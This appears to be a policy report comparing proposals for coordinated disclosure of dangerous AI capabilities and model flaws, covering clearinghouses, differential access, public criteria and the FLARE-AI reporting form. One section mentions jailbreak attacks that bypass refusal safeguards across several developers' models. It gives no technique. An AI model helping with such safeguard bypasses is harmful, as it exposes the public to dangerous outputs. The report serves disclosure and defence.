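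The coordinator would decide what is urgent by adapting a method that CISA uses for software flaws. CISA's staff consider factors such as a flaw's likely effect on the public and choose a response, such as "track" or "act", instead of giving the flaw a severity score. Reports would describe a model's test results and the developer's precautions, but not the model's design or training methods, which a thief could use to build a competing model.

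As in software disclosure, defenders hear before the public. A single office also helps finders know whom to tell. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports.

Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter version of the proposal, explain that incident reports aren't enough because they come after something has gone wrong, while capability reports can come before. They wanted to put the coordinator in the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which already received such reports under an order by President Biden.

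The bureau looks like a worse location now. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. A developer that reported a dangerous capability to the bureau would be giving evidence to an office that could restrict its product. NIST may be a better choice because it isn't a regulator.

Trump's June 2026 order adopted parts of the idea through voluntary previews and a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, but it doesn't require developers to report dangerous capabilities. The 2024 proposal covers only American companies, law and government, a large gap that O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

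### Differential access

Differential access, a strategy published in 2025, means giving defenders more use of a model's hacking abilities than attackers get. A developer chooses between three approaches. Under "Promote Access", the developer spreads the model widely and may pay defenders to adopt it. Under "Manage Access", it gives different groups different levels of access. Under "Deny by Default", it gives access only to a few selected defenders.

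The developer starts by rating the model's skills in several areas of hacking, from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating is its highest one, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5. The developer then sets a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source code, and looks for defenders who can help achieve it. It judges how securely each defender could use the model and how much other people depend on that defender. The developer should generally be more selective when the model is more capable.

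With Manage Access, for example, the maker of a major operating system might be allowed to automate a whole simulated attack. A security researcher could write code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, but not plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else would get the ordinary safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 tiers work in much the same way, although it is unclear whether either company drew on this strategy.

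Even Deny by Default is supposed to help people who never get the model. Whoever runs the model could use it to attack other organisations' systems, with their permission, and report what they find. A water company, for example, could then learn about its systems' weaknesses without having to keep a dangerous model secure.

This matters because the selection otherwise favours organisations that are already well protected. Schools, hospitals and water companies are attractive targets but often can't afford basic security tools. The strategy's proponents accept that tiers could widen this gap in protection, and suggest giving priority to companies whose work protects others. But the developer still chooses, and nothing in the selection process requires it to explain its choice.

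### Public criteria for early access

Aspen Digital published a proposal to take this choice out of individual developers' hands. Its four authors want a public debate to settle the rules for early access, in the way that the software industry developed common rules for disclosing flaws. The models and the flaws they find would stay secret, but anyone could read the rules. These would have to answer five questions:

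- Who is eligible?
- What must participants do in return?
- In what order do they get access, and how does the group grow?
- Who brings participants together and coordinates them?
- Who defines the rules of use, including the penalties for misuse?

One proposal is that eligibility for early access should depend on how much harm an organisation's failure would cause, or on whether its technology makes it especially likely to find something useful. Under the same proposal, participants should handle the model securely and share what they learn, and access should widen in phases so that repairs can begin before the model's abilities spread.

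The proposal is vaguer about who would be in charge. It names several existing bodies that could coordinate, including groups convened by NIST, but doesn't choose one. The claim that it needs no heavy regulation or new licences is plausible as long as developers cooperate, but someone would need the authority to overrule a developer that ignored the criteria.

One of their better arguments is that no developer knows all the technology that critical infrastructure depends on, so a private list will probably leave out important systems. They also point out that a company left out of a secret process can't tell whether it was excluded because of risk, relevance or relationships. All four authors work for Comcast, which might benefit from the rules they want because it runs communications networks, one of the sectors they say private selection could miss. Public criteria would at least let outsiders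 check for that kind of bias.

Since October 2026, Anthropic has answered some of these questions by publishing who can apply for each of its tiers and what precautions they must take. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST criteria that would do something similar for the government's previews.

### Flaws in the models themselves

AI models also have flaws of their own, some of which let users bypass the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The same trick can work on models from several developers. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published attacks that worked on many chatbots.

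Someone who finds a flaw and wants to warn every affected developer has to contact each one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. It found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

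FLARE-AI is a common form for reporting AI flaws, with only six required fields. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the finder can download the finished report or send it to several developers, government agencies and incident databases at once. FLARE-AI suggests recipients but doesn't keep a copy of the report.

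Suppose three developers share a flaw and each needs ten days to fix it. If the finder waits for each fix before contacting the next developer, the last model stays vulnerable for 30 days, compared with ten if the finder tells all three at once. Telling them at once also prevents the first developer's fix from giving attackers a clue about the other two models.

People who find flaws in a model may keep quiet if they fear legal trouble. Testing a model's safeguards can break its terms of use, and O'Brien and colleagues describe cases where the test could be illegal, such as making a banned substance to check a model's recipe. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and report responsibly. Longpre and colleagues consider this essential, but a reporting form can't provide it. Developers can promise not to sue, but only the government can protect testers from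 prosecution.

O'Brien and colleagues also propose protecting whistleblowers. In one of their scenarios, academics find that a biological design tool can create dangerous viruses that DNA manufacturers' checks would miss. If the developer doesn't pass on the warning, the academics can take it directly to the coordinator.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it. A demo is online, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

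### How the proposals compare

| | Clearinghouse | Differential access | Aspen Digital's public criteria | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government coordinator | The developer | Undecided; the rules come from a public debate | The person reporting the flaw |
| Who comes first | Agencies and companies that can respond to the risk | Defenders who are secure and whom many others rely on | Organisations whose failure would do the most harm, or that are likely to find useful results | All the recipients the finder selects |
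| What the public sees | Nothing until defenders have had time to act | Whatever the developer chooses | The criteria and rules, but not the flaws | Whatever the finder or recipients publish |
| When the advantage ends | When the capability becomes public or attackers get it | When the developer widens access or similar models become available | In phases, with no set dates | No set date |
| How to appeal a refusal | No procedure described | No step for appeals | Not among the five questions | No appeal, but the finder can send the report elsewhere |

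None of these proposals allows appeals, which is a weakness. In software disclosure, someone who finds a flaw can publish it at the deadline if the maker ignores them, which gives the maker a reason to listen. A company that can't get early access to a model has no comparable way to pressure the developer.

In a basic appeal, the company would get a written reason and a second decision from someone who wasn't involved in the first. The appeal would also have to be quick, because if open-weight models catch up in six months, a company that wins after a three-month appeal will have lost half of its head start.

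### Five situations

The table applies each proposal to five kinds of case.

| Situation | Clearinghouse | Differential access | Public criteria | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw that someone can patch | Adds an unnecessary step between finder and maker | Can give the maker a model to help with repairs | Participants share lessons with others in their field | Useful only if the flaw is in an AI system |
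| A weakness without a patch | Can organise a replacement or other defence | Can limit who uses the model to look for similar weaknesses | Could show which operators qualify for early help | Could spread the details too widely |
| A new dangerous capability | Designed for this | Settles who can use the model | Lets outsiders check how the developer chose users | Accepts the report, but nobody has to act |
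| A flaw shared by several models | Can warn other developers, if competition law allows it | Each developer can restrict its own model | Participants could warn one another | Designed for this |
| An incident under way | Covers capabilities, not incidents | The developer can cut off a user's access | Sets penalties for misuse in advance | Accepts the report, but may not reach the victim |

No single order suits all five cases. The maker of a faulty program should hear first because it can write the patch. Nobody can patch a broken encryption method, so a small group should get the details while everyone else is advised to switch. Warnings about a new capability are most needed by people who take months to prepare. When several models share a flaw, competing developers should be told at the same time. The victim of a break-in needs to hear within hours, even if it was never on a list of trusted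 partners.

The order should depend mostly on who can reduce the harm and whether they need the full details to do it. Sometimes one event calls for several orders because different parties need different information. In the Hugging Face attack, JFrog needed a report it could use to patch the flaw in its software. Other developers and governments needed to know that large numbers of agents could coordinate an attack, and Hugging Face needed to know which of its systems the agents had entered.

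### How many people should know?

Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so it is best to share the benefits of a secret more widely than the secret itself. For example, a developer can scan a hospital's software and give the hospital the results without giving it the model. Anthropic's Claude Security and OpenAI's Daybreak partners already offer such services. The public warnings about encryption followed the same principle.

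This makes the hospital dependent on whichever companies have the model, and the scan results could still leak. It also doesn't work for a software maker, which needs the details of a flaw to fix it. The AI developer can start with the software makers whose repairs protect the most people and add others in phases, roughly as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

### Should a warning wait until someone has checked it?

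False alarms waste defenders' time, but checking every detail before warning them gives attackers more time to act. Those who can check a claim or protect themselves with little effort should therefore get a short, clearly labelled early warning, while a public alert can wait for stronger evidence. O'Brien and colleagues note that US federal agencies must already report a cyber incident to CISA within one hour.

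The coordinator would also need a strict limit on what it accepts. An office designed for at most 1,000 reports a year would reach its limit in 48 days at the rate Anthropic was reporting flaws to open-source maintainers in 2026. O'Brien and colleagues suggest prioritizing finders with a good record. They also warn that companies may report too much if the rules are vague and they fear punishment for leaving something out.

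In 2024, they noticed that evaluators and developers had no clear way to settle disputes about how serious a finding was. The dispute over Fable's safeguards two years later exposed the same problem.

One solution is to let officials impose a temporary restriction before the evidence is complete. The restriction could expire after three days, for example, unless independent testers confirmed the danger. Anthropic's draft severity scale could help testers decide, but it doesn't establish who makes the final decision.

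### Can a government that hacks run the warning system?

IAPS, an AI policy institute, points out that the NSA's director must consult CISA and other officials before deciding which models the government's review covers. CISA, whose mission is defensive, can therefore give advice, but it can't overrule the head of an agency that also spies.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this classified process with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria and keep records that courts or independent experts can eventually review.

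The strongest answer is to separate defence from intelligence work. An agency that doesn't spy should receive the warnings, and officials who find a software flaw with an early model should report it to the software's maker by default. Keeping a flaw secret should require the consent of agencies responsible for defence. The United States already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. It is unclear how officials apply it to flaws they find while previewing a model.

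The Federation of American Scientists wants research centres, including the one that houses CERT/CC, to check the NSA's standards. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no financial reason to go easy on a model. But they have contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the government than of the companies.

### Should developers choose their own partners?

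A developer knows its model well and can choose partners quickly. But it also has a reason to favour large customers and keep out its competitors. Aspen Digital warns that early access can distort competition even among companies that don't build AI. If two security firms sell to the same hospitals and only one gets a new model, that firm can offer a better service for months, and some hospitals that switch to it may never switch back.

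The developer could still run the programme if it applied public criteria and someone else reviewed its refusals. Those criteria should reflect what an applicant does for other people's security, not how much it spends. Publishing every member's name would show hackers whose accounts to target, but an outside reviewer could see the full list in confidence and report whether the developer had followed its own rules.

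Anthropic's published requirements are a partial solution. For the top tier, Anthropic and the government review applicants jointly, but this review isn't an appeal, and it gives a second body the power to reject them.

### Who could trade on a warning?

Someone who hears early about a serious weakness can sell shares or cryptocurrency before the price falls, or buy shares in a company likely to benefit. The swings in the prices of Bitcoin and Cloudflare shares around the December encryption warnings showed how much money could be at stake. Aspen Digital's conditions for participants include secure handling and sharing lessons, but don't mention trading.

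The best safeguard is to keep a dated list of who received the warning and require each recipient to agree in writing not to trade on it or pass it on. In the United States, trading on confidential information is generally illegal if it breaches a duty to the person who provided it. A signed agreement makes that duty easier to prove, and investigators can compare the list with trading records.

Many listed companies already restrict when employees can trade. It is unclear whether the recipients of the encryption briefings had to accept similar restrictions.

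Such a ban wouldn't stop people who work out the secret for themselves, and it would be hard to enforce abroad. It also shouldn't stop a company from using the warning to protect its own systems, even if investors notice the change and draw conclusions. Issuing the general warning to everyone at the same time would help, preferably while stock markets are closed, though cryptocurrencies trade around the clock.
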